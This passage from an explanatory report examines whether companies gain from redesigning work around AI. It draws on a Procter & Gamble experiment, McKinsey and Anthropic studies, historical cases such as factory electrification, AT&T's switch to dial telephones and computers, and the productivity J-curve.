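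This seems to be partly because AI supplied some of what a colleague from another department would have contributed. Researchers working without AI tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but people from both departments wrote more balanced proposals when they used AI.

A company should be careful about abolishing teams on this evidence. AI improved people's ideas but did little to help them choose the best one. Choosing among twice as many proposals would take more work, and the company might want to assign some of the freed employees to it. Pairs also do things the graders did not score. For example, a researcher who helped write a proposal may be more willing to work on the product later.

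The experiment paired people at random, and they met by video for one day, so people who have worked together for years might add more to each other's ideas. Participants with AI also received an hour's training on it, which may explain some of their advantage. Today's AI systems are far more capable than GPT-4, so the value of a human partner may have changed since 2024.

Procter & Gamble had an interest in the research. An earlier version of the paper (2025) lists four of the company's employees among its 11 authors. It also discloses that the company made gifts to the Digital Data Design Institute and had paid another author, Karim Lakhani, as a consultant. But the researchers had registered their plans in advance and the graders did not know which proposals involved AI, so it would have been hard to bias the main result.

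The larger limitation is that even after a good proposal, a company must still test the product, manufacture it and persuade shops to stock it. If its laboratories are already full, better proposals will have to wait, and its profits may not change.

### McKinsey's high performers

In the McKinsey survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, respondents from many more companies answered direct questions about profit. The high performers, who credited AI with at least 5 per cent of EBIT, were about three times as likely as other respondents to report redesigned workflows.

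Respondents at organisations that used AI included 92 high performers and 1,429 others. One can use these numbers to estimate how many of the organisations that redesigned their work did well.

| Approximate number of respondents | Redesigned workflows | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| High performers | 68 | 24 |
| Others | 357 | 1,072 |
| High performers as a share of the column | 16% | 2% |

Respondents whose organisations had redesigned their work were about seven times as likely as the others to be high performers, but only about one in six of them were. Some of the rest may have gained, but by less than 5 per cent of EBIT, and others may have finished their redesign too recently to profit from it. Even so, the figures are little evidence that redesign reliably produces large gains. MIT Sloan's *Stop debating automation vs. augmentation* (2026) favours redesign as a way to grow, but advises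 companies to choose only a few valuable workflows because each one requires substantial investment.

Redesign was also less common among high performers a year earlier, when 55 per cent reported it. The other 45 per cent had, by their own account, done well without it.

The high-performer group had only 92 people, so the share of them that redesigned work could easily be nine percentage points higher or lower in a different sample. That difference is too small to close the gap with the other respondents, and the survey has more serious problems than the size of this group.

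One problem is that the same person judged both the redesign and its results. Few companies can separate AI's contribution to profit from everything else that affects it, so an enthusiast could well give a high estimate and also describe a modest reorganisation as fundamental. A sceptic might do the opposite. Such answers would make redesign look profitable even if it had no effect.

Success may also lead to redesign. A company that earns a good return from its first AI projects has money for larger ones, and its employees have a reason to cooperate. Alternatively, good management may produce both success and redesign. High performers were twice as likely as others to say that their leaders were committed to AI and that they had a process for measuring its effects. They were more than twice as likely to devote over 15 per cent of their technology budget to AI. The survey cannot show how much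 of their success came from redesign and how much from spending or management attention.

McKinsey also earns fees from advising companies on such changes, so it has an interest in concluding that redesign improves results. But it has published findings that do little to promote its business, including that the share of organisations with any effect on EBIT had not grown in a year.

The same survey shows that forecasts about AI can be far off. In 2025, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the next year. In 2026, only 14 per cent reported that it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change. McKinsey found the same pattern among 552 people who took part in both years, so a change in respondents does not seem to explain the gap. Now 39 per cent expect a reduction in the coming year. If they overestimate in the same proportion as last year's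 respondents, about 17 per cent will see one.

### Interviews at 58 companies

Interviews can show what a company changed, which is hard to learn from a survey question about "fundamental" redesign. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Anthropic's Claude AI models. The companies described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it.

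Faisal (2026) explains in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose the companies for variety and did not try to make them representative. All were in the United States, and they ranged from start-ups built around AI to century-old firms. They included law firms, hedge funds and trucking companies.

The interviews covered nearly 300 uses of AI, according to AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), a Czech article about the report. The most valuable uses tended to require the most organisational change, such as new roles, new approval procedures or a department rebuilt around AI. Tools for making presentations or looking up data were among the least valuable. They were easy to introduce but changed little about how anyone worked.

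One explanation, from an operations director at a hospitality company, is that individual employees don't have the authority to change how work gets done. At the insurer, a clerk can use AI to write a letter in half the time, but only someone more senior can decide that small claims no longer need a manager's signature.

Most of the value came from doing more or better work. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, reports that 55 per cent of the uses raised the company's output, 19 per cent cut its costs and 7 per cent directly benefited employees. AI Founders reports that about 19 per cent of the uses had not yet produced any business value.

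Huxiu reports that two-thirds of the companies had hired fewer people because of AI and nine had cut back on outsourcing, but only two had eliminated jobs through automation and laid people off.

The link between reorganisation and value suggests that reorganising helps, but the causation could run the other way. Managers are unlikely to rebuild a department for a use of AI they expect to be trivial, so the uses that led to reorganisation were probably more promising from the start. The companies were also all still Anthropic's customers, which leaves out any that had reorganised around Claude, regretted it and cancelled. Anthropic also benefits if companies believe they should build their work around AI.

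### Who drafts, who reviews

In legal work, a redesign can do more than save labour. AI can now draft some of the documents that junior lawyers traditionally draft and senior lawyers correct. If a firm simply hands that drafting to AI, the juniors lose the practice.

Huxiu describes a different arrangement in which AI writes the draft and the junior and senior lawyers review it together, so that the junior can develop judgement. The firm saves less than it could because it still pays for the junior's time, but it may avoid a later shortage of experienced staff. It is not yet clear whether juniors learn as much from reviewing a draft as from writing one.

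Other attempts at change failed. AI Founders reports that one law firm's central office built automations that the intended users hardly touched. Elsewhere, employees built their own tools, including one that replaced a product costing $10,000 a year, but someone has to maintain that tool after the person who built it moves on.

The most common obstacle in the interviews was having too much AI output to review (49 mentions), followed by employees' resistance (43) and the need for expert checking and testing (42). Sceptical customers came up only 13 times and regulation four times. These counts show how often people raised a problem, not how serious it was. But in about 5 per cent of all AI uses, reviewing the output took up all the time that AI had saved.

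Some of the extra work fell on colleagues. Interviewees described heavy users who sent other departments long AI-written documents, such as seven pages of instructions for the IT team. The sender might spend seconds on a message that takes the recipient ten minutes or more to understand. A company that measures only the sender's productivity would count this as an improvement.

Employees at one company were also reluctant to reveal how much time AI saved them. An executive there found that they wanted to use the ten hours a week to walk their dogs. Companies may therefore underestimate how much time AI saves, which makes it harder to see where redesigning work would be worthwhile.

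### A bottleneck at Anthropic

Anthropic has also studied its own workforce, and the results suggest that reviewing can limit even a company that has gone unusually far in organising its work around AI. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. The company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts.

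The researchers also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so the result does not just reflect better employees choosing to use AI. But there could be other causes, such as fast-growing demand for AI, which might have helped sales staff close more deals anyway. The company was also studying the benefits of its own product.

The agents soon produced more than people could read. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. They responded by building tools to track the agents and spending more time supervising them.

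By the bottleneck formula, faster AI agents add little once most of the time in a process goes to work that needs a person's attention. The company then has to decide which AI output can go unchecked, based on how often the AI makes mistakes and how serious they are.

Junior staff make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hires than before, and its hiring managers now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement. Experienced people are presumably better at supervising agents. If other companies redesign their work in the same way, redesign could lead to the same shortage of experts as cutting junior jobs to save money.

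## How long did companies take to reorganise around earlier technologies?

Few companies have used today's AI long enough to show how long it takes to redesign work around it, so the best evidence comes from earlier technologies. US factories began using electric motors in the 1880s but mostly did not reorganise around them until the 1920s. The telephone company AT&T began replacing its operators with automatic switches in 1919, 30 years after the switches were invented, and finished in 1978. Large companies that bought computers in the late 1980s and early 1990s gained far more over five to seven years than over one. Waiting was often more profitable, so slow change alone does not show that managers were short-sighted.

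### From one large motor to many small ones

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, recounts how the economic historian Paul David tried to explain this puzzle in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by comparing computers with electric power. Economists class both as general-purpose technologies, which spread across the economy and lead people to invent new ways of using them.

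A steam-powered factory usually had one engine, which turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling of each floor. Belts ran from the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows alongside the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces what changed when electric motors arrived, probably in 1883. At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with one or more large motors and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, a single motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but the work on the factory floor stayed the same.

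From the 1890s, some factories divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a shorter shaft. They could then switch off any group they did not need, and typically used 20 to 25 per cent less coal. But fuel made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of production, so the saving was less than 1 per cent of total costs.

The largest gains came when manufacturers put a separate motor on each machine. With no shafts overhead, they could arrange the machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled less. Cranes could carry heavy parts through the clear space above. Roofs could be lighter, and a failed motor stopped only one machine.

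In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports on electric drive. Many had raised output by 20 to 30 per cent or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Even free power to drive the machines would have cut production costs by only about 5 per cent. The reports came from early adopters, who probably had more to gain than most, so typical gains may have been smaller.

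Separate motors also cost more to install. Each had to be powerful enough for its machine's heaviest load, but machines sharing a motor rarely all needed full power at once, so separate motors often needed five to seven times as much capacity in total. A manager who compared only power and equipment costs could reasonably have kept the shafts.

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power capacity driving US factory machinery |
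|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |

These shares include motors that turned old-style shafts, so factories reorganised more slowly than the shares rose. Devine estimates that separate motors became the most common form of electric drive only after the First World War. One shoe factory in Maine still used an electric motor to turn its shafts in 1962.

### Why manufacturers kept their old factories

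David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked. Suppose a manufacturer's steam-era factory makes goods for $90 each in wages, materials and fuel. An electric factory would reduce that to $75, but building it would add $25 per item over its lifetime, for a total of $100. The manufacturer is better off keeping the old factory, because it has already paid for the building.

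A new company has to pay for a building either way. If an old-style factory costs $20 per item to build, its goods cost $110 each, so the electric factory is cheaper. New companies would therefore adopt the technology first. Established ones would follow as their buildings wore out or they needed to expand, even though none of them is impatient or ignorant in this example.

Manufacturers also had to wait for cheap electricity and suitable machines. Factories bought the power for 36 per cent of their motor capacity from utilities in 1909 and for 57 per cent by 1919. The utilities made electricity available to many small manufacturers for the first time. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts and were slow to redesign them. A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as only a trend.

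Productivity rose sharply once these obstacles eased. David and Wright report that total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

Higher wages, as well as electricity, may have led companies to reorganise. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and in the 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had more reason to use labour well. David and Wright argue that electric power and expensive labour reinforced each other, at a time when companies were also investing heavily in new plant.

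### AT&T's telephone operators

AT&T took far longer to move from manual to automatic telephone switching, even though old buildings were much less of an obstacle. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889, but AT&T didn't install its first dial telephones until November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. About 32 per cent of its network used dial by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940. The last manual exchange closed in 1978.

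AT&T was well placed to automate because it was the largest company in the United States for most of the twentieth century, had access to capital and made its own equipment. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) chose to study it in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* partly because these advantages rule out several common explanations for slow adoption.

The technology itself caused some of the delay. AT&T's trials of automatic equipment in the early 1900s did not improve service or save significant amounts of money. The company tested the equipment almost continuously from 1907, and in 1917 it recommended automatic switching for large cities with several exchanges. Its engineers expected automatic switching to reduce the number of operators needed by 70 to 80 per cent.

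AT&T had designed its whole business around operators. An operator answered the caller, connected the call or passed it to a colleague, monitored it, and wrote the billing ticket. Replacing operators therefore changed many other tasks.

| Part of the business | With operators | With dial telephones |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone numbers | Callers spoke the name of an exchange and a four-digit number | Letters on the dial let callers spell the start of the exchange's name |
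| Equipment | Manual switchboards and telephones without dials | New switches, telephones and directories, and sometimes new buildings |
| Billing and help | Operators monitored calls and helped callers who had trouble | Other staff and new procedures took over this work |
| Customers | They told the operator whom they wanted | They learned to dial from demonstrations, newspapers and radio |
| Costs | Operators' wages were the main cost that rose with the number of calls | More spending on machinery, while price changes still needed regulators' approval |

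Telephone numbering shows how a small detail could block the change to dial service. In a city with several exchanges, a caller might ask for an exchange name and four digits, but a dial with only numbers could not transmit the name. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the numbers. Feigenbaum and Gross note that dial service may not have been possible without this solution.

### A model of one task that affects all the others

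Feigenbaum and Gross use a model to show why a cheaper machine can raise a company's costs. Every activity in the business involves its own task and one shared task, such as switching calls. Apart from a factor that is the same in every case, the cost of an activity is:

cost = 1 − (α/2) × (number of its two tasks automated) − β if both use the same method

Here α/2 is the direct saving from automating one task, and β is the saving from having the two tasks fit together. With the invented values α = 0.2 and β = 0.15, the costs are as follows.

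| What the company automates | Cost of each activity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 |
| Only the shared task | 0.90 |
| Everything | 0.65 |

Automating only the shared task saves 0.10 directly but loses 0.15 because the task no longer fits the rest of the business. The loss exceeds the saving whenever β is greater than α/2. Automating everything cuts the cost to 0.65, but a company with ten activities must then pay for 11 investments instead of one, so it may sensibly wait until the technology improves or its market grows.

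### Why small towns waited until the 1970s

The model helps to explain why AT&T started late, but by 1919 the company knew how to make the change. The decades it then took to finish had more to do with the size of its markets. A network of n subscribers has n × (n − 1) / 2 possible connections, so ten subscribers have 45 and 45,000 have more than a billion. Operators in large cities struggled with this complexity, and AT&T feared it would run out of suitable workers. A few operators could manage in a small town, so an expensive switch brought little benefit there.

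Feigenbaum and Gross studied cities of up to 100,000 people. They compared cities before and after they adopted dial telephone service with cities that had not yet adopted it. After adoption, the number of operators fell by nearly half, while the numbers of clerks and mechanics grew. Telephone companies still needed operators for long-distance calls, directory inquiries and emergencies.

AT&T was a regulated monopoly for most of this period, but Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that a lack of competition made it slow, because regulators let it raise prices to earn a return on new equipment, which gave it a reason to invest. However, some independent telephone companies used Strowger's system long before AT&T did, including in rural areas where they could not easily staff a switchboard all night. Companies with a smaller existing system to protect could evidently move sooner, so AT&T's history does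 not show that every telephone company needed 90 years.

### Computers over one year and seven

In *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) used data on 527 large US firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, computers added about as much to output as their cost would suggest. Over five to seven years, they added up to five times as much.

To measure this, Brynjolfsson and Hitt first calculated how much of a firm's growth its other inputs could not explain:

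unexplained growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

Each share is the input's cost divided by the value of output, and capital here excludes computers. They then tested how closely the unexplained growth followed growth in the firm's stock of computers. To see why the length of the comparison matters, suppose a company buys computers that cost $1 million a year to own, then spends the next few years retraining staff and changing how they work.

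| Period compared | Rise in yearly computer cost | Rise in yearly output | What the comparison suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase to year 1 | $1 million | $1 million | Computers just pay for themselves |
| Year 3 to year 4 | none | $1 million | The gain has nothing to do with computers |
| Before the purchase to year 6 | $1 million | $4 million | Each dollar spent on computers adds $4 |

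Single-year comparisons would miss most of the gain from computers, because output rises in later years, when the company buys none. A comparison over several years includes both the purchase and the later rise in output.

The calculation divides the gain by the cost of computers alone. The company also paid for training and reorganisation, so the result does not mean it earned four times what it spent. Brynjolfsson and Hitt interpret the larger long-run figure as a sign that firms invested in more than computers. Economists later modelled such delays formally as the productivity J-curve.

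Part of the pattern could have other causes. Random errors in a firm's records of its computers can be large compared with a one-year change, which makes computers look less useful than they are. Over seven years, the real change is larger, so the errors matter less. Successful firms might also buy more computers because they are growing. The data covered only eight years, so the longest possible comparison was seven years, and the gains may have continued beyond that.

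The gains can also fail to show up in company accounts. In a draft of the study from 2000, Brynjolfsson and Hitt describe a wholesaler that reorganised its warehouse around a computerised inventory system. It needed much less stock of each product, but it used the freed space to sell more kinds of product, so its total stock hardly changed. Its total factor productivity nevertheless grew by more than 9 per cent a quarter.

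### Computers, skills and decisions

Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) found in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* that information technology, reorganised workplaces and new products and services were complements, meaning that each was worth more when combined with the others. In a 1999 version of the study, they described the reorganised workplaces as having broader jobs, more decisions made by ordinary staff and more self-managing teams. Firms that combined these changes also tended to employ more skilled workers.

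If two changes are complements, firms should tend to adopt them together, and adopting both should raise productivity by more than the sum of the separate gains. For example, if computers alone raise productivity by 2 per cent and giving staff more authority alone raises it by 1 per cent, doing both should raise it by more than 3 per cent. Bresnahan and colleagues found both patterns.

But a well-managed firm might buy good computers, hire skilled people and trust them with decisions without any of these depending on the others. The study therefore supports the case for redesign but doesn't prove it. It also covers large firms when many were already reorganising for other reasons, including the reengineering movement that Hammer had helped to start.

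### The reengineering boom

Hammer and James Champy's book *Reengineering the Corporation* (1993) made the idea fashionable in business. Balachandran's *Business Process Reengineering* cites a 1994 survey by the consultancy CSC Index in which 69 per cent of US companies were doing some reengineering, and a 1996 survey in which 60 per cent had undertaken a formal project in the previous two years. According to strategy+business, a consulting industry worth $50 billion had grown up around reengineering by 1994.

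Some reengineering projects saved a lot of time and money. Bain's *The User's Guide to Reengineering* describes one that halved semiconductor development time and another that cut a contract process from seven weeks to three and halved its cost. Bain is a consultancy and chose its own examples, so they don't show how common such savings were.

Companies also used reengineering to justify job cuts, and middle managers turned against it. According to strategy+business, Hammer became a symbol of downsizing and later admitted in a newspaper interview that he had been wrong. Champy apologised in print, and Davenport, who had helped develop the idea, wrote an article criticising it.

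### The 70 per cent failure rate

Writers often say that 70 per cent of reengineering projects fail, or 70 per cent of all attempts at organisational change. The figure seems to have started with Hammer and Champy, whose "unscientific estimate", in a passage reproduced by Quotewise, was that 50 to 70 per cent of organisations did not achieve "the dramatic results they intended".

The claim grew stronger as others repeated it. Bain dropped the lower end of the range and wrote that 70 per cent of efforts "fail", citing Hammer. In 2000 Michael Beer and Nitin Nohria applied the figure to all change initiatives in Harvard Business Review without giving a source, as StrategyU's *Do 70% of change initiatives really fail?* points out. The magazine strategy+business wrote that studies had established that at least 70 per cent of reengineering projects made things worse.

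These claims are very different. An insurer that aims to cut the time for a claim from ten days to three, but only gets it down to six, has still made a large improvement, even though it has not achieved the dramatic result it intended. According to StrategyU, Hammer himself objected in 1995 that reengineering had no inherent failure rate.

In *Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?*, Hughes (2011) checked five prominent publications that gave this failure rate, including those by Hammer and Champy and by Beer and Nohria, and found no valid and reliable evidence for it. In the same journal that year, Burnes and Jackson (2011) wrote in *Success and failure in organizational change* that there was "substantial evidence" for a failure rate of about 70 per cent. Hughes later complained that a 2021 article had cited his paper as support for the claim that change fails.

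Jones, Firth, Ogunseyin and colleagues analysed 200 case studies of organisational change and found that most of the projects counted as successes. This does not show that failure is rare, because people may be keener to write about changes that went well.

Whether managers who avoided such projects were being short-termist depends partly on how often the projects really failed. In the earlier example of an insurer choosing between cost cuts and a redesign, the redesign was the better choice only if its chance of success was above about 59 per cent. If 70 per cent of such projects really earned nothing, managers who avoided them would be serving the company's owners well. If most missed their targets but still brought worthwhile gains, avoiding them could be expensive. The evidence from the 1990s is too poor to tell which is closer to the truth.

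### Which delays apply to AI?

Companies adopting AI have less reason to wait for old factories to wear out, because they can rent AI by the month and use it on computers they already own. An old claims system that works well enough and would be expensive to replace can still delay a redesign, just as a serviceable factory could, although connecting new software to it is usually easier than moving a row of machines attached to a shaft.

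AI is also easier for companies to get than cheap electricity once was. Electric motors took more than three decades to provide half of the power capacity for factory machinery, partly because many manufacturers could not buy cheap electricity. Nearly nine in ten respondents in McKinsey's 2026 survey said their organisations already used AI regularly, so a lack of access alone cannot explain why so few had redesigned their work.

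The interlocking tasks at AT&T are a closer parallel to AI. If an insurer lets AI settle claims, it may have to change its payment system, fraud checks, customer letters and staff authority together, and may need a regulator's approval. Feigenbaum and Gross draw the same parallel, but they also point out that some automation needs few other changes, as when washing machines replaced hand laundering. A company should likewise be able to use AI quickly for a task that stands alone.

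Size may again affect how quickly companies reorganise. A small insurer can buy the same AI as a large one, but it has fewer claims over which to spread the cost of reorganising. A redesign that costs $1 million and lasts ten years adds $1 to the cost of each claim at a company that handles 100,000 a year, and $100 at one that handles 1,000. Small companies may therefore wait until they can buy a ready-made process.

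Computers are probably the best guide to timing, because companies could install them without rebuilding a factory but still had to change jobs and procedures. Five to seven years from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would be late 2027 to late 2029. This is a rough guide at best, because many of the firms that Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied had used computers for years before 1987, and many companies began using AI well after 2022. AI might also help companies redesign the work around it, which electric motors could not do.

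The histories also concern technologies that eventually succeeded. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) expected computers to bring large gains but warned that such transitions usually take decades, that the gains are "neither assured" and that money spent on failed approaches could outweigh them. US productivity growth did rise, to 2.7 per cent a year between 1995 and 2000 according to Brynjolfsson and Hitt, about double the average of the previous 25 years. But some economists, including Robert Gordon, argued that the gains were mostly in making computers rather than in using them. A company that has gained little from AI so far could be in the early years of a slow success, or it could have chosen a use that will never repay the cost of reorganising.

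## Do companies that adopt AI get worse before they get better?

Some do, but the evidence that they get worse is stronger than the evidence that they recover. US manufacturing plants that used more AI were at first slightly less productive than similar plants that used less, and there are signs that AI disrupted their work. Early adopters later grew a little faster than other firms, but this comparison includes only firms that survived, and the gains so far are smaller than the losses. Among large listed companies, profit margins are lower in the early stages of adoption and higher in the most advanced stage, though that pattern could arise even if AI had no effect on profit.

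### The productivity J-curve

Measured productivity can fall after a company adopts a new technology, even if its staff are working as well as ever. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) attribute this to the way official figures treat intangible investment, such as training and reorganisation, which a general-purpose technology needs a lot of. Statisticians count the wages of the people who do this work as an input but mostly leave what they build out of output, so productivity looks too low. When the company later puts the new process to use, output rises, but statisticians overlook the process as an input, so productivity looks too high. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

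Growth in total factor productivity is normally the growth in output that inputs do not explain, as in the study of computers:

measured growth = gY − sK × gK − sL × gL

Each g is a yearly growth rate. Y is output, K is buildings and equipment, and L is labour. The weights sK and sL are the shares of output that pay for equipment and labour.

The corrected version adds intangible investment to output and intangible capital to the inputs:

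true growth = (1 − η) × gY + η × gI − (sK × gK + sU × gU + sL × gL)

I is this year's intangible investment, and η is its share of total output. U is the stock of intangible capital the company has already built up, such as trained staff and working procedures. The shares in the bracket are now shares of the larger total.

Nobody records U directly, so Brynjolfsson and his co-authors assume that it grows as fast as K. They also allow for a common shortcut in official statistics, which treats all income that does not go to workers as a return on equipment. The equation then becomes much simpler:

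true growth = (1 − η) × measured growth + η × (gI − gK)

The last term creates the J-curve. Suppose that intangible investment is 5 per cent of total output, the stock of capital grows by 4 per cent a year and measured productivity grows by 1 per cent. If intangible investment is growing by 20 per cent a year, as it might soon after a technology appears, true productivity growth is 0.95 + 0.8, or 1.75 per cent, so the measured figure is too low. If intangible investment later stops growing, true growth is 0.95 − 0.2, or 0.75 per cent, and the measured figure is too high.

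### A company that reorganises

The same thing can happen in a single company. Suppose a company has 100 employees, each of whom costs $100,000 a year and produces goods worth $100,000. For two years it moves ten of them from production to redesigning its processes, losing $2 million of output. They then return to their old jobs. The owners need $0.5 million a year from the new process to cover its upkeep and eventual obsolescence and to earn a normal return.

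| | Before | Each year of the redesign | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff producing goods | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Staff redesigning processes | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Goods produced | $10 million | $9 million | $10.5 million |
| Value of redesign work | 0 | $1 million | 0 |
| Yearly cost of using the new process | 0 | 0 | $0.5 million |
| Measured productivity | 100 | 90 | 105 |
| True productivity | 100 | 100 | 100 |

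Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent and ends up 5 per cent above where it started, but true productivity never changes, because the company has made an investment and earned only a normal return on it. If the new process raised output to $12 million, measured productivity would reach 120 and true productivity about 114, so the company would have become more productive, but by less than the measured increase.

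Even if productivity only appears to fall, profit does fall, and the owners receive $1 million less in each year of the redesign.

### Estimating investment that nobody records

To apply the model to the US economy, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated intangible investment from the stock market. If investors value a company at more than the cost of its buildings and equipment, the difference may reflect intangible capital. Syverson (2022), in slides also titled *The Productivity J-Curve*, reports that a dollar of ordinary assets adds about a dollar to a company's market value, while a dollar of research spending adds about two. An earlier study estimated about $12 for computers, with a wide margin of error. The main calculation uses $10.

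Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that US total factor productivity was 15.9 per cent higher at the end of 2017 than official measures showed, once they included the intangibles that went with computer hardware and software. Intangible investment distorts measured productivity growth only when its pace changes, so research spending caused little error despite its size, because it had grown steadily for decades.

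The method depends heavily on the $10 figure. Companies that buy many computers may also be worth more because they face weak competition or because investors are too optimistic, neither of which is intangible capital. The J-curve also doesn't explain why US productivity growth slowed after 2004, one of the puzzles that made economists interested in it. Syverson reports that the correction makes the slowdown larger. In 2022, he thought AI might only just be starting to distort the national figures.

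### Mismeasurement and disruption

Syverson calls the J-curve a "(mis-)measurement phenomenon", but a company that adopts AI can also get worse at its work. Suppose a factory lets an AI system adjust the settings of a production line. To find better settings, the system has to try some that turn out to be worse, so the factory produces less than it would have if it had left the line alone. The factory may also keep the old line running as a backup, or a faster machine may send the next one more half-finished parts than it can handle.

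If a productivity dip is caused only by mismeasurement, the missing output has gone into something useful, whereas output lost to disruption may leave nothing behind except experience. The two can occur together, and both would show up as low productivity, so researchers have to study what happens inside the factory to tell them apart.

### AI in US factories

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, a preliminary study by McElheran, Yang, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), provides the most detailed evidence on the dip. The researchers worked with the US Census Bureau and used two datasets. One covers about 28,500 manufacturing plants in 2021 and comes from a compulsory survey that plant managers typically fill in. The other follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, includes their AI use in 2017, and tracks their growth until 2021.

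All of this came before ChatGPT. The AI included machine vision that checks products for defects, software that predicts when equipment will fail, and self-driving factory vehicles. Only 23 per cent of plants used any of it in 2021, and most of those used it for a small part of their work.

McElheran and colleagues combined each plant's answers into an index of AI use and estimated how productivity changes with a one-standard-deviation increase in that index.

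| Comparison | Productivity with one standard deviation more AI |
|---|---|
| Similar plants in 2021 | 1.33% lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | about 2% lower |
| Plants whose use of AI depended on having the expertise, 2021 | about 44% lower |

The first result depends on which differences between plants the researchers account for. Plants with more AI produced more in total, because they tended to be larger. Among plants of the same size and industry, those with more AI produced about as much per worker as the others. The loss appears only when the researchers also account for buildings and equipment, because the plants with more AI used more equipment to produce the same amount.

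The second analysis compares each firm with its own past, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between firms. It assumes that almost no manufacturers used AI in 2012, which seems reasonable.

Struggling plants might turn to AI for help, which would make it look worse than it is. Researchers who study new technology usually worry about the opposite bias, that good companies adopt it first and make it look better than it is. McElheran and colleagues found that plants with lower output per worker in 2019 used somewhat more AI in 2021, though the link was statistically weak. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, a shorter paper from the same team (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), concludes that earlier productivity does not predict AI use.

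### Where the 44 per cent comes from

McElheran and colleagues separated the effect of AI from the effect of the kind of plant that adopts it by using an instrumental variable, which is a factor that affects a plant's productivity only by changing how much AI it uses. They chose managers' answers to a question about what held back their plant's use of AI. About 12 per cent of managers named a lack of AI expertise, and the study compared their plants with the rest.

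Plants without this problem used about 0.083 standard deviations more AI, and their output per worker was about 6 per cent lower. If AI accounts for the whole difference, an increase of one full standard deviation in AI use would have about 12 times the effect (1 ÷ 0.083). After adjusting for equipment, the estimated loss is about 44 per cent of total factor productivity, with a margin of error from roughly 13 to 65 per cent.

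The figure describes only the plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on expertise. The study calls these plants marginal adopters, and they make up about 3 per cent of the sample. A digitally advanced manufacturer with an obvious use for AI would adopt it anyway and hire the experts it needs, while a small workshop that makes one-off parts would not adopt it even if its manager knew the subject well, so neither affects the estimate.

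These plants were poorly placed to use AI. They were more likely than average to belong to a company with several plants and to sell online, but 60 per cent less likely to be highly digitalised and 48 per cent less likely to share a site with headquarters. They probably had too little data for the AI to learn from. The 44 per cent productivity loss from AI is therefore not an estimate for a typical factory.

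Even for the marginal adopters, the estimate is reliable only if its assumption holds. Multiplying by 12 also magnifies any productivity difference between the two groups that AI adoption didn't cause. A manager who reports no lack of AI expertise might be well informed, or might know too little about AI to see what is missing. An overconfident manager could harm productivity in other ways.

McElheran and colleagues controlled for staff education and management practices. They also looked at workshops with varied one-off orders and at single-plant firms, two groups in which the answer about expertise made no difference to AI use. It made no significant difference to productivity in either group, which supports the assumption. They describe the estimate as one part of a "collage of evidence" and do not treat it as definitive.

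### Unfinished goods, robots and jobs

A rise in half-finished goods suggests that AI disrupted production. Their value rose by about $2.9 million for each additional standard deviation of AI use, compared with an average rise of about $0.4 million across all plants. Many US manufacturers follow "lean" methods, which keep these stocks low so that problems show up quickly. The buildup suggests that the stages of production no longer fitted together well, and a statistical error would not cause it.

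Plants that used more AI also acquired more industrial robots and employed fewer people. The estimated fall in employment was about 43 per cent, and output per worker fell too, so cutting jobs did not prevent the productivity loss. These estimates all use the same instrumental variable, so their size, like that of the productivity loss, applies only to the marginal adopters.

Disruption and mismeasurement also seem to affect different companies. *Unveiling the J-curve* (Bijnens, Konings and Putseys, 2025) found that intangible investment distorts measured productivity most among small, young firms with little equipment. In US manufacturing, the largest losses were at old plants.

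### What old plants lost

Plants at least 25 years old account for most or all of the loss. McElheran and colleagues estimate that AI lowered total factor productivity at these plants by 68 per cent per standard deviation, again among marginal adopters. The estimated effect at younger plants was close to zero.

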